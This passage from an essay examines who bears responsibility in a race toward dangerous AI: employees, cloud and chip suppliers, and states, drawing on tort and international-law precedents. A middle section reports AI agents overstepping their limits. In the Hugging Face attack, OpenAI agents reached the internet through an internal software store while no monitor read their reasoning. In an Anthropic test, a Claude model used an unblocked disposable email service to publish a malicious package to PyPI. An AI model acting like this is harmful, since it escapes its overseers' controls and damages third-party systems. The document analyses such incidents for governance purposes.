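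Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks everyone else must follow him. "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic," she told Shapira in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. Alexander thinks almost the opposite, because Plan C needs people who care about safety inside the companies most likely to lead.

Both positions ignore differences between jobs. A pretraining researcher makes models more powerful, which Coxon came to think his company should not be doing alone. Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities may lower the risk, unless the tests serve mainly to reassure customers. An employee who stays to make the company more careful has the same defence George would have had if he had taken the job to slow the research down, and it can fail in the same way. Such an employee should be able to name a decision they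 influenced and one that would make them leave, because a high salary makes it too easy to believe that one is a good influence. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that Coxon has pledged to donate his shares in the company, which at least removes that doubt in his case.

Responsibility also depends on authority. Anthropic can sign a mutual-pause pledge, write its safety policy and decide what it tells legislators, none of which a junior engineer can do on its behalf. The company is responsible for those choices even if every engineer is replaceable. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. People in such positions who say that competitive pressure keeps their companies from slowing down also help to put that pressure on each other.

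Ordinary employees have a different kind of power, because a company can easily replace one researcher but not several hundred at once. Together they can change what their company does, even when the company can't change the course of the race alone. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, Coxon urged his fellow researchers to "call for different conditions" and suggested that slowing the race might take formal pacing agreements between laboratories. The 1,171 people who signed the letter addressed their request to the US government, but they could make a similar request to their employers, starting with a pledge to stop if rival companies do.

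## How responsible are cloud providers and other suppliers?

Suppliers can slow a company down by refusing to sell to it, much as employees can by refusing to work for it. The most advanced AI models need data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips. These data centres cost so much to build that developers often rent them from cloud providers, which let customers use their machines remotely. Cloud providers buy many of their chips from designers such as Nvidia, which rely on manufacturers such as Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make them.

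A few very large companies dominate this supply, and most also build AI models. Anthropic's share prospectus of October 2026 describes it in unusual detail. The table combines figures from Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to spend | The supplier's other interests |
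|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Builds the rival model Grok |
| Google | $111 billion | Owns shares in Anthropic, builds rival models |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion, to April 2036 | Owns shares in Anthropic, builds rival models |
| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion, to 2033 and 2034 | Smaller cloud companies |
| Microsoft | $31 billion | Long-standing partner of OpenAI |

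Amazon and Google handled 47 per cent of Anthropic's sales in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that such relationships could create conflicts of interest and reduce its access to computing. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, so their power over the company comes mainly from supplying its computing and handling its sales.

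All these suppliers depend on a small number of chip makers. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic identified its reliance on chips made in Taiwan, particularly by TSMC, as a significant vulnerability.

### When could a supplier stop a dangerous project?

The cloud provider P in the earlier example could stop three developers because they had no other supplier. A real provider can stop a project only if the developer needs its machines and can't replace them in time.

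Suppose a developer rents equal amounts of computing from five suppliers and plans a dangerous training run. If one supplier refuses, the developer can move machines from other work to the run. The number of refusals needed to prevent the run therefore depends on how much of the developer's computing it requires.

| Share of the developer's computing the run needs | Suppliers that must refuse | Each supplier's degree of responsibility if none refuses |
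|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 70% | 2 | 1/2 |
| 50% | 3 | 1/3 |
| 30% | 4 | 1/4 |

This assumes that machines in different places are interchangeable, but the chips in a training run have to be closely synchronized. The supplier hosting the run may therefore be pivotal even if the other four have enough machines between them.

The effect of refusing service also depends on how much notice the supplier must give. If the developer needs six months to find replacements and the supplier must give three months' notice, the developer goes without service for only three months. If the supplier must give six months' notice, the developer can switch without any interruption.

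Stopping one developer doesn't prevent a catastrophe that another would cause anyway, so a supplier is pivotal only if every developer close to building a dangerous system depends on it. No cloud provider is in this position, if only because Google and SpaceX can train models in their own data centres. TSMC comes closer, but installed chips would keep working if it stopped making new ones. A chip maker can therefore slow much of the industry over several years, while a cloud provider can stop a few customers much sooner.

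A supplier's ability to see what its customers are doing affects whether it is to blame for not using its power, but not whether it is pivotal.

### SpaceX and Anthropic

In May 2026 SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic badly needed the chips. It had planned for tenfold annual growth, but its revenue and usage were growing at a rate of 80-fold a year, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Musk had called Anthropic "evil" three months before the deal (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago*).

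Musk said that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, but Roytburg notes that it is unclear whether the contract includes this right. In May, SpaceX told investors that either side could end the agreements with 90 days' notice (quoted in Willison 2026). A week later, Musk said the notice period would begin only after a 180-day lease (CNA, *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*). *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors 2026) reports that the companies have since expanded the deal and that neither can give notice before January 2027. If the notice period is still 90 days, SpaceX could not end the service by giving notice before about April 2027.

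Anthropic depends on SpaceX more than the contract totals suggest. It expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. Its minimum commitment to Amazon averages about $0.9 billion a month over ten years, although payments may vary from year to year. Replacing SpaceX would be difficult while computing capacity is scarce. According to the Greek news site Newsbeast, Anthropic also warned investors that its other infrastructure might not cover the loss of a large facility.

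Even so, SpaceX probably couldn't stop Anthropic from training a dangerous model. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic uses Colossus 1 to run existing models, not to train new ones. Losing it would hurt customers first. It might also slow Anthropic's research, since Claude writes most of the company's code, but Anthropic could give its own researchers priority over customers. Andrew Moore, a former head of Google's cloud AI business, told Roytburg that Anthropic would have contingency plans for the next three, six and twelve months.

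SpaceX is therefore not pivotal to a catastrophe that Anthropic or any of its rivals could cause alone. At most, it is jointly pivotal with Anthropic's other large suppliers and whoever could stop the rivals. If SpaceX withdrew its machines from Anthropic, it might use them to train Grok. Musk has said that SpaceX might need them back if computing became very scarce. Moving the machines to Grok would leave the total computing power in the AI race unchanged, and the risk would fall only if SpaceX were the more careful developer.

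Withdrawing would also be expensive for SpaceX. By November, the company was earning more than half its revenue from renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026).

### Customer checks and reporting

The best-known proposal for giving cloud providers safety duties predates these contracts. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argued that the providers should have four roles:

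- **Securing** models and data against theft and attack.
- **Keeping records** of who uses large amounts of computing.
- **Verifying** customers' identities and some facts about what they are doing.
- **Enforcing** rules by limiting or suspending service.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023, directed the US government to make cloud providers identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend record-keeping and checks to American customers training the largest models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

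American rules on suppliers have since concentrated on keeping computing power away from rival countries. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added checks for companies that manufacture and package advanced chips, in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. In November 2026 the bureau issued a much broader rule about renting chips remotely.

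Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips subject to American export controls to a foreign data centre if they know the centre will supply computing above a set limit to companies based in China, Russia, Macau or any of 20 other places. The limit is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is about 0.3 per cent of the number of chips in Colossus 1.

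The duties continue after the sale. A data centre that later starts serving such a company needs permission even if it had no part in importing the chips, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. If a data centre can't or won't give an exporter enough information about its customers, the bureau presumes that the exporter knows of a violation. This is a strict version of the principle that an actor is responsible for what it should have known. Exporters must also look beyond the immediate customer, because that customer might be training models for someone else.

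WilmerHale doubts whether the bureau has the authority for every part of the rule. The bureau had previously advised that renting out computing was not an export, and had asked Congress for the power to regulate it. The House of Representatives passed a bill to grant that power in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports, but the bill has not become law. The rule takes effect when it is published in the Federal Register. Publication was still pending on 3 December, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

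This rule restricts suppliers according to where their customers are based, not how dangerous the customers' projects are. It would not require SpaceX to report or stop a large training run by Anthropic.

The European Union's AI Act also puts the main duties on model providers and deployers. Companies that provide general-purpose AI models have had obligations since August 2025, and organisations that deploy high-risk systems have separate duties to oversee and monitor them, as Wang (2026) sets out in *Final Authority in AI Governance*. A company that only rents out computers is neither a model provider nor a deployer. Google has duties under the Act because it makes models, but those duties don't require it to supervise the models that Anthropic trains on Google's machines.

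### Duties based on control

In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) assign duties on a different basis. They use theories from criminology to examine 18 incidents in which AI agents departed from rules or instructions. One theory holds that a crime needs a likely offender, a suitable target and the absence of anyone able to protect it. A *handler* can prevent the crime by controlling the offender, a *guardian* by protecting the target, and a *place manager* by controlling the setting. Lemieux and Abouzeid give duties of prevention to whoever holds these positions, taking account of their resources, role and the harm they could foresee. They keep these duties separate from blame and legal liability.

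In the attack on Hugging Face in July, all three kinds of control failed. OpenAI was the handler, but it had no monitor reading its agents' reasoning during the test. It was also the place manager, but the agents had a route to the internet through its internal software store. Hugging Face was the guardian, but its security system did not alert the staff on call. Any one of these controls might have stopped the attack if it had worked, so both companies may have been pivotal.

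A supplier's responsibility can also depend on whether we judge it by control or by pivotality. In one of Anthropic's tests, a Claude model needed an email address to publish a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of software. It found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked and published the package, which fifteen systems installed. If PyPI had blocked that service, the model might have found another, so it is unclear whether PyPI was pivotal. But PyPI controls who can publish there, which is enough to give it some duty to make abuse harder.

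Lemieux and Abouzeid don't assign duties to companies that rent out computing power. By their reasoning, such a company would be a place manager, because it controls the machines and can disconnect them. If another supplier started serving a reckless developer, the company would still have the same duty to check large customers, though its degree of responsibility would fall.

The weakness of this approach is that almost everyone controls something. An electricity company could also shut down a data centre, but few people would expect it to inspect training runs. Lemieux and Abouzeid accept that being able to prevent harm doesn't by itself create a legal duty. Their evidence can't show how much to ask of each party either, because it consists of incidents that someone noticed and disclosed, and none was a catastrophe.

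Control is a better basis than pivotality for deciding which suppliers have a duty. Every large cloud provider should know who its biggest customers are and have a way to cut them off. Pivotality is more useful for deciding where regulators should concentrate, because a government that wants to stop a particular project also needs to know which suppliers the developer could not replace.

### What a supplier can know

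The AI experts surveyed in 2025 may have given infrastructure providers comparatively low ratings partly because these companies often don't know what their customers are doing.

Heim and colleagues point out that cloud providers already have billing records and basic data on how customers use their hardware. From these they can probably tell whether a customer is training a large model or running an existing one, and how much computing power the customer has used. Without access to the customer's code and data, they can't tell what the model is learning from or whether the customer has tested it for dangerous abilities.

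A provider may therefore know that a customer is training a huge model but not that the model is dangerous. Ignorance is a weaker excuse when the customer is a leading developer. Anthropic warns in its own prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from AI, so its suppliers can hardly claim that this kind of harm was unforeseeable. A provider has a much better excuse if an unknown customer disguises its training run or splits it among several providers. Heim and colleagues list detecting such evasion as an unsolved problem.

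Customers also have good reasons to keep their work private. A cloud provider that inspected every customer's code could see trade secrets and patients' medical records. Heim and colleagues propose limiting the checks to customers whose projects cost at least tens of millions of dollars, and relying as far as possible on information that providers already collect. Banks and airlines already have to identify their customers and refuse some of them. More detailed checks might eventually use *confidential computing*, which could let a customer prove a fact about its training run without revealing the data.

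Contracts are a harder obstacle to suspending service. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft hundreds of billions of dollars whether or not it uses their machines, so it can fairly expect reliable service in return. A sudden suspension could also harm hospitals and businesses that rely on Claude. A supplier and its customer should therefore agree, before signing, on what would justify a suspension and which services would continue. A supplier that signs a ten-year contract without such a clause can't later use the contract as a complete excuse for continuing service, because it chose to give up the power to suspend it.

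### Where refused customers go

Suppliers can say, as developers do, that someone else would serve the customer if they refused, and there is evidence for this. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced chips after the United States limited sales to China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese companies could no longer buy the chips, but it appeared they could legally rent them in nearby data centres.

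Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, has been accused of helping to provide restricted chips to China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme would need support from several countries to stop developers from moving to places with weaker rules. The American rule of November 2026 is meant to prevent such moves by covering data centres worldwide. Neither approach can stop a developer that gets enough chips from a supplier outside the system.

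When computing is scarce, a customer that loses its supplier may have to wait months for replacement machines. But scarcity also lets the supplier quickly rent the same machines to someone else. Refusing one dangerous customer reduces the total risk only if the next customer is safer or the delay gives others time to act. A supplier that knows its customer is reckless should still refuse, for the same reason that George might refuse the weapons job, but it shouldn't expect to prevent much by refusing alone.

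### Who decides who may compute?

A supplier that can cut off a dangerous developer can also cut off a competitor. Musk, for example, claimed the right to reclaim Anthropic's machines if it harmed humanity, but he runs a rival AI company and did not say who would decide whether it had. Willison presumes that Musk would decide, and calls this a new kind of supply risk.

Wang raises a similar worry about AI developers that control how their customers use models. These developers would have "authority without consequence", because the customer suffers if the developer's decision is wrong. The worry is at least as serious for a cloud provider, which knows less about the model and may profit if its customer fails.

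Heim and colleagues see cloud providers mainly as intermediaries that would help enforce government rules. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, suggests a way to make their decisions more predictable. Cloud providers, AI developers and government agencies would file plans with a public authority, saying what they would do in particular emergencies and what would trigger their response. They might also have to deposit money that they would lose if they failed to act. Such plans would be especially useful for suppliers that are only jointly pivotal, because each would have more reason to suspend service if it knew that the others would too.

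A government with the power to order suspensions could use it to punish a developer for restricting how its tools are used. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow its tools to be used in certain offensive operations, according to Newsbeast. Any suspension order should therefore state its reasons and be open to rapid appeal before an independent court.

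Suppliers that build their own models need a further restriction. If SpaceX suspended Anthropic's service on safety grounds, it should have to leave the machines Anthropic had been using idle until an independent body had reviewed the decision. SpaceX would then have much less to gain from a false alarm, and a justified suspension would take computing power out of the AI race instead of transferring it to Grok.

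## What does the law ask of companies and states whose own efforts would not have sufficed?

If victims of a catastrophe sued a cloud provider, the provider would probably reply that its customer could have rented the same machines elsewhere, and under the but-for test that reply would defeat the claim. Judges saw long ago that the test lets each of several wrongdoers escape liability by pointing to the others, and they have made exceptions to it. They devised most of these exceptions for victims who couldn't prove whose conduct had harmed them, which is a different problem from the one the four AI developers raise.

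### Fires, pills and asbestos

The closest precedent for the four developers is *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), in which a fire started by a railway engine may have merged with other fires before it burned the plaintiff's property. The Supreme Court of Minnesota upheld a verdict against the railway because it was enough that the engine's fire had been a material factor in the damage. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law that judges often follow, now has a more direct rule, under which each of several acts counts as a cause if each alone would have been enough to cause the harm at the same time. Under this rule, all four developers caused the disaster.

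Courts have disagreed about what happens if the other fire was natural. In *Kingston v. Chicago & North Western Railway* (1927), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held a railway liable for a fire that had joined another of unknown origin, but said the railway would have had a defence if it had proved the other fire was natural. The Restatement rejects this distinction. Its rule would treat Adam, whose solvent joined a natural poison in the lake, the same as Alice, whose solvent joined her neighbours'.

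Judith Sindell blamed her tumours on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent a miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES, and decades later nobody could tell whose pills her mother had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay in proportion to its share of the market unless it could prove that it had not made the pills her mother had taken.

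Lawyers call this rule *market-share liability*, and it makes sense over many cases. A company that sold 20 per cent of the pills caused roughly 20 per cent of the injuries, so if it pays 20 per cent of the damages in every case, its total payments will about match the harm it did. An AI catastrophe might happen only once, in which case a developer's payments could not average out this way.

In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several employers had carelessly exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. Doctors couldn't tell whose asbestos had started the disease. The House of Lords held that a worker needed to prove only that an employer had materially increased the risk. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk, but within months Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma, so a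 victim can again recover full damages from any one liable employer.

*Sindell* and *Fairchild* would be useful precedents if terrorists had made a pathogen with the help of one of four companies' models and nobody could discover which. The terrorists could not have made it without that company's model, and the victims would lack only the evidence to identify the company. When four systems each cause the same disaster, the facts may be clear, and the rule about fires fits better.

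An "increase in risk" is also ambiguous when rivals create risks of their own. If each of the four systems independently has a 90 per cent chance of causing a disaster, A's project hardly changes the total risk, but it creates a 90 per cent risk on its own. In *Barker*, the Lords wanted to divide liability by how long and how heavily each employer had exposed the worker, which doesn't depend on how much each exposure added to the total risk. A would be liable on that approach, though there is no agreed unit for exposure to dangerous AI.

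The rules also differ in how much A would have to pay. The table compares them on the assumption that the four developers contributed equally and that a court was willing to apply each rule to them.

| Rule | What victims could claim from A | After an equal fifth developer joins |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Nothing | Nothing |
| Several sufficient causes, with each liable for the whole | Up to 100% | Up to 100% |
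| Market share | 25% | 20% |
| Share of the risk, as in *Barker* | 25% | 20% |

Dilution does little harm when it affects only how the companies divide the damages among themselves. But if B, C and D are bankrupt or out of reach abroad, victims who can claim only a quarter of their losses from A will not recover the rest. Making each company liable for the whole shifts that loss to A, which seems fairer as long as A was at fault. No liability rule helps victims much if the damage exceeds the companies' combined assets.

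### The farmer and the power company

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide, lives below a lake that is growing as glaciers melt. In 2015 he sued RWE, a German power company, over the danger that the lake would flood his home. Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims* explains that RWE had produced about 0.38 per cent of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions. Lliuya asked the company to pay the same share of the cost of protecting his property, roughly €17,000.

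Lliuya relied on a rule that lets a property owner require anyone interfering with the property to stop. An owner who deals with an imminent threat himself can recover the cost, and CMS's *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action* notes that this applies regardless of fault. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm accepted most of Lliuya's legal argument but dismissed the claim.

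The court was willing to treat RWE's emissions as a necessary condition of the threat, even though many others had contributed. It also held that RWE could have known since the mid-1960s that burning coal would help to melt glaciers, because a company of that size has to keep up with the science. This is a demanding "should have known" standard for foreseeability. RWE argued that its emissions were lawful and covered by permits, but the court replied that permits do not oblige others to tolerate damage to their property.

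RWE also argued that 0.38 per cent was too little to matter. According to Columbia Law School, the court answered that it had to judge a contribution against the other contributions, not by its percentage alone. RWE's was very large by that comparison, as one study ranked the company 42nd among the world's major emitters.

This comparison avoids part of the dilution problem. If twice as many companies had each emitted as much as RWE, its share of the total would have been smaller, but its emissions would have been just as large compared with those of the other companies. The drawback is that nobody might be liable for a harm caused by millions of equally small emitters. Linklaters' *Peruvian farmer's defeat against RWE* points out that the court did not say how large a share has to be for an emitter to be liable.

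Lliuya lost because he could not prove a serious enough threat to his own house. Court-appointed experts put the chance of a flood reaching it within 30 years at 1 per cent. He wanted the court to multiply this figure by two to four to allow for future warming. The judges thought the experts had already accounted for future warming, and said that even the higher figure would be too low, at less than 5 per cent.

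The court's remarks on liability were therefore not needed for its decision, and Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green* (2025) stresses that they do not bind other courts. They also fit AI less well than they seem to. RWE made some difference to the lake because every tonne of carbon dioxide melts a little more ice, just as each of Glover's bandits made some difference by taking one bean from every plate. But if any one of four AI systems is enough for a disaster, A's contribution may make no difference to the harm. A claimant would then need the rule about merging fires as well as the Hamm court's reasoning.

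### Serbia's duty to prevent genocide

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. Bosnia brought a case against Serbia, which had supported these forces with money and military help. The International Court of Justice (2007) found that Serbia had neither committed the genocide nor been complicit in it, but it found by twelve votes to three that Serbia had broken its duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent it.

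The Court rejected as irrelevant the defence that a state could not have prevented the genocide anyway, even if the state can prove it. A state must use every means reasonably available to it to prevent genocide, but it does not have to succeed. The judges added that "the combined efforts of several States" might achieve what one state's efforts could not. A state can therefore break this duty even when it could have prevented the genocide only together with other states.

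Under the strategy test, an actor is responsible only if it could have guaranteed a good outcome, so Serbia would not have been responsible. The Court's test is closer to the best-effort test for committees, but it covers a series of decisions over time, a case in which critics thought the best-effort test was unclear.

How much a state must do depends on its capacity to influence the people who may commit genocide. That capacity depends on distance, political and other links, and what international law allows the state to do. Serbia had more influence over the Bosnian Serb forces than any other party to the Genocide Convention. It claimed to have been powerless but could not show that it had tried anything to prevent genocide.

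The duty to prevent genocide begins as soon as a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. A state is complicit only if it gave help while fully aware that genocide was happening or about to happen. The Court could not establish that the leaders in Belgrade knew of the decision to kill the men of Srebrenica. But they knew how deep the hatred was, and a European Union negotiator had personally told President Slobodan Milošević how worried he was about Srebrenica's people.

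Oddly, a state breaks the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide actually takes place. If it ignores a serious risk and the would-be killers happen to change their minds, it has not broken the duty, although it behaved just as badly as if they had gone ahead. The same kind of luck separates a reckless developer whose project fails from one whose project works.

### A breach that costs nothing

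Having found a breach, the International Court of Justice applied a much stricter test to Bosnia's claim for compensation. Bosnia had to show with sufficient certainty that the genocide would not have happened if Serbia had done its duty. It could not, and the Court decided by thirteen votes to two that compensation was not appropriate. Bosnia received a formal declaration that Serbia had broken the convention.

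So Serbia could not excuse its failure by saying that its efforts would have been futile, but it did not have to pay compensation because of the same doubt about what it could have achieved. The two tests are consistent, since one concerns how a state behaved and the other concerns which losses it caused. But together they leave a gap in overdetermined cases. If ten states could have prevented a catastrophe only by acting together and none of them tried, all ten would be in breach but none would owe compensation.

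In 2019 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands narrowed this gap in a case about the same massacre. Dutch peacekeepers had sheltered thousands of people at their base near Srebrenica, and when they helped to evacuate it, they did not give about 350 men the choice of staying. The court found that these men would have had a 10 per cent chance of escaping their killers if they had stayed, so it held the Dutch state liable for 10 per cent of their families' losses.

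Paying for a lost chance is a sensible compromise between full compensation and none. If developer A's three rivals would each have followed its halt with an independent probability of 50 per cent, the chance that all three would have stopped was one in eight, so A would owe an eighth of the damage. But A would owe almost nothing if its rivals were determined to continue. The lost-chance rule has the same weakness as measuring blame by how much an actor could have changed the probability of harm, because a developer owes less when its rivals are more reckless.

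The International Court has not always been as strict as it was with Bosnia. In 2022 it ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for damage from a war in which several states and armed groups had fought. In a province that Uganda had occupied, the Court required Uganda to prove that its failures had not caused a given injury. The more control a state had, the stronger the reason to put the burden of proof on it.

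### A drop in the ocean

The best-known case of a state arguing that its own contribution is too small to matter is also Dutch. The environmental group Urgenda sued the Netherlands for doing too little about climate change. The government replied that the country produced only around half a per cent of the world's emissions, and that cutting its share would hardly affect the climate. In 2019 the Supreme Court nonetheless ordered it to reduce emissions by at least 25 per cent from their 1990 level by the end of 2020.

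The court rejected the "drop in the ocean" defence for two main reasons. First, every state could point to the others or to its own small share, so accepting the defence would mean that none could be made to do its part. Second, the world can emit only a limited amount of carbon dioxide before warming becomes dangerous, so every cut leaves a little more room and none is negligible.

Only the first answer applies easily to an AI race. Halting one of four dangerous projects doesn't make the disaster a quarter smaller if any one of the other three is enough to cause it. The first answer is a rule for judges, chosen partly because of what would happen if every judge followed it. It resembles Buterin's objection to Plan C, that people should act on principles that others could share. It works better here because courts can enforce it against more than one party, although Dutch courts can't enforce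 it against China.

Companies have had some success in resisting court orders by arguing that others would step in. In 2024 the Court of Appeal in The Hague agreed that the oil company Shell had a duty to help prevent dangerous climate change. But it refused to order a fixed percentage cut in emissions from the fuel Shell sells, partly because Shell could comply by no longer reselling other companies' fuel, which someone else would then resell. Milieudefensie, the group that brought the case, appealed to the Supreme Court.

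The two Dutch cases are easier to reconcile than they look. An order against Shell would have moved the harm to another company, because a rival trader would have taken over its petrol sales, and a court has good reason to avoid an order that achieves nothing. When a country closes its coal power stations, nobody takes over its emissions in quite the same way. In a case against an AI developer, a court would have to ask whether rivals would absorb the developer's staff, chips and customers. A judge who suspected that they would might still find the developer at fault, but choose an order that is harder to sidestep, such as independent safety tests for every system it builds.

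In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that all states, including those outside the climate treaties, have a duty to take care to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state that fails to control its companies' emissions can be in breach of this duty even though many others are also failing, and scientists can estimate how much each state has contributed.

The opinion treats breach and compensation as separate questions, as the judgment on Serbia did. A state can breach its duty of care even if no one proves what damage followed. To obtain compensation, an injured state must show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the breach and its losses. The Court acknowledged that this is harder for climate change than for a local source of pollution, but did not think it impossible. The opinion isn't binding, and it leaves open how a court would calculate what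 any one state should pay.

### When several states are responsible

In 2001 the United Nations' International Law Commission adopted a set of articles containing the general rules on wrongful acts by states. Under Article 47, when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, an injured state can hold each of them responsible. The injured state can't recover more than it lost in total, and a state that pays may be able to claim part of the money back from the others. If states act separately and their acts add up to one injury, as when several pollute the same river, the Commission's commentary says only that each is responsible for its own conduct.

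That gives little guidance on how to divide the compensation. *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont and colleagues, 2020) tried to fill the gap. Its fifteen principles cover injuries that courts can't divide into separate parts. Contributions to such an injury are *concurrent* if each would have been enough to cause it, and *cumulative* if it took several together. Under the principles, the but-for test does not apply to concurrent contributions. If American and Iraqi planes bombed the same hospital at the same moment, each state would be responsible, even though the other's bombs alone would have destroyed it.

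Another of their examples seems to be in the wrong category. In 2011 a boat carrying 72 people ran out of fuel off Libya and drifted until only 11 were left alive. Italy and Malta both had vessels in the area and received distress signals. Nollkaemper and colleagues suggest that each state's failure to attempt a rescue would have been sufficient for the deaths. But if either state could have saved the passengers, neither failure was sufficient without the other. Each was necessary for the deaths, so the but-for test works.

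They also cover cases where states together contribute more than was needed to cause the harm. In one example, fifteen states release enough pollution between them to wipe out a marine species, and five more add to it. The additional five share responsibility, because a state should not escape it merely by pointing out that others have already done the damage. If all twenty release the same amount and the pollution from any fifteen is enough, at least six would have had to hold back to save the species, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. The principles would still make each state liable for the whole loss, unless its contribution was negligible.

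A state that paid in full could then claim against the others. In practice, the richest and most accessible state would be sued first, and it might wait a long time for the others to repay it. The principles would also oblige each responsible state to make sure that the others meet their obligations to stop. This duty is useful for an AI race, because a government that could do little by halting its own companies would still have to press other governments to halt theirs.

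Academics wrote the principles, and no state has to follow them. *On the Benefit of Reinventing the Wheel* (2020), published in the same journal, criticises them for making an already complex subject more complex. Nollkaemper writes in *Unravelling a Paradox of Shared Responsibility* that the law increasingly recognises shared responsibility, but international courts remain poorly placed to decide such cases.

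Under the principles, states share responsibility only if they have broken an obligation that already binds them, so a state that contributes to a disaster without breaking one is not responsible. This is the condition most likely to defeat a claim about AI.

### What each state could change alone

The United States holds roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union about 5 per cent, according to *AI race needs a brake pedal* in The Korea Times. This lead does not mean that the United States' actions determine whether someone builds dangerous AI.

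If the United States halted its own developers, the leading projects would stop and China's could carry on. How much time this would gain depends on the size of the American lead. Trump has put it at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. Others think it is much smaller, and Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, cites a report that American companies are months ahead. (A follower that copies the leader might also need longer than its lag suggests, as one model of states racing predicts.)

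China could change less than the United States by stopping alone, since the leading developers would carry on. But its stopping would remove the reason American politicians most often give for refusing to slow down. If only these two countries can build a dangerous system, and either could do so alone, preventing it requires both to stop, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If a third country could also build one, each country's degree of responsibility would fall to 1/3.

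Capacity to influence, the measure in the judgment on Serbia, also includes what a state can do to others' projects.

| State | By restraining its own developers | By other means |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Gain time, up to the length of its lead | Restrict chips and remote access to them, organise its allies |
| China | Remove a rival and the main American argument for racing | Restrict minerals that chip makers need, set conditions for its AI partners |
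| States with key suppliers | Usually little | Slow the production of advanced chips |
| States that host data centres | Usually little | Refuse to host projects that have left stricter countries |
| Other smaller states | Very little | Test models, join verification schemes, bring legal cases |

These other means have limits too. In November, days after his government restricted remote access to American chips, Trump said that if the United States didn't sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Arms dealers make the same excuse, and it may be partly true, but making chips takes years. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind.

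China in turn can limit exports of gallium, germanium and antimony. It had suspended a ban on selling them to the United States, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* says this suspension was due to expire in late November. Each country uses export controls mainly to compete, so the controls have shown how the two could slow each other down but have not made either more careful.

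A few smaller countries have more power over the AI race than one would expect from their own AI industries. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands could slow the industry's growth everywhere, but it could not switch off the chips that developers already own. Most other countries are in a weaker position, and Kumari warns that they may have to live with rules that the two leading powers set.

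Working together would help states whose own efforts would not suffice. In the Korea Times article, Nicolas Miailhe, who runs a forum for diplomacy on AI safety, suggests that such countries combine their research institutes and computing budgets. That would give them a stronger claim to take part in inspections. Australia, Canada, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and others already cooperate through a network of AI safety institutes. Such countries are also customers and allies that both sides want. Asia Times reports that China agreed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at one conference in July 2026. Those 28 could ask for safety commitments in return more easily as a group than alone.

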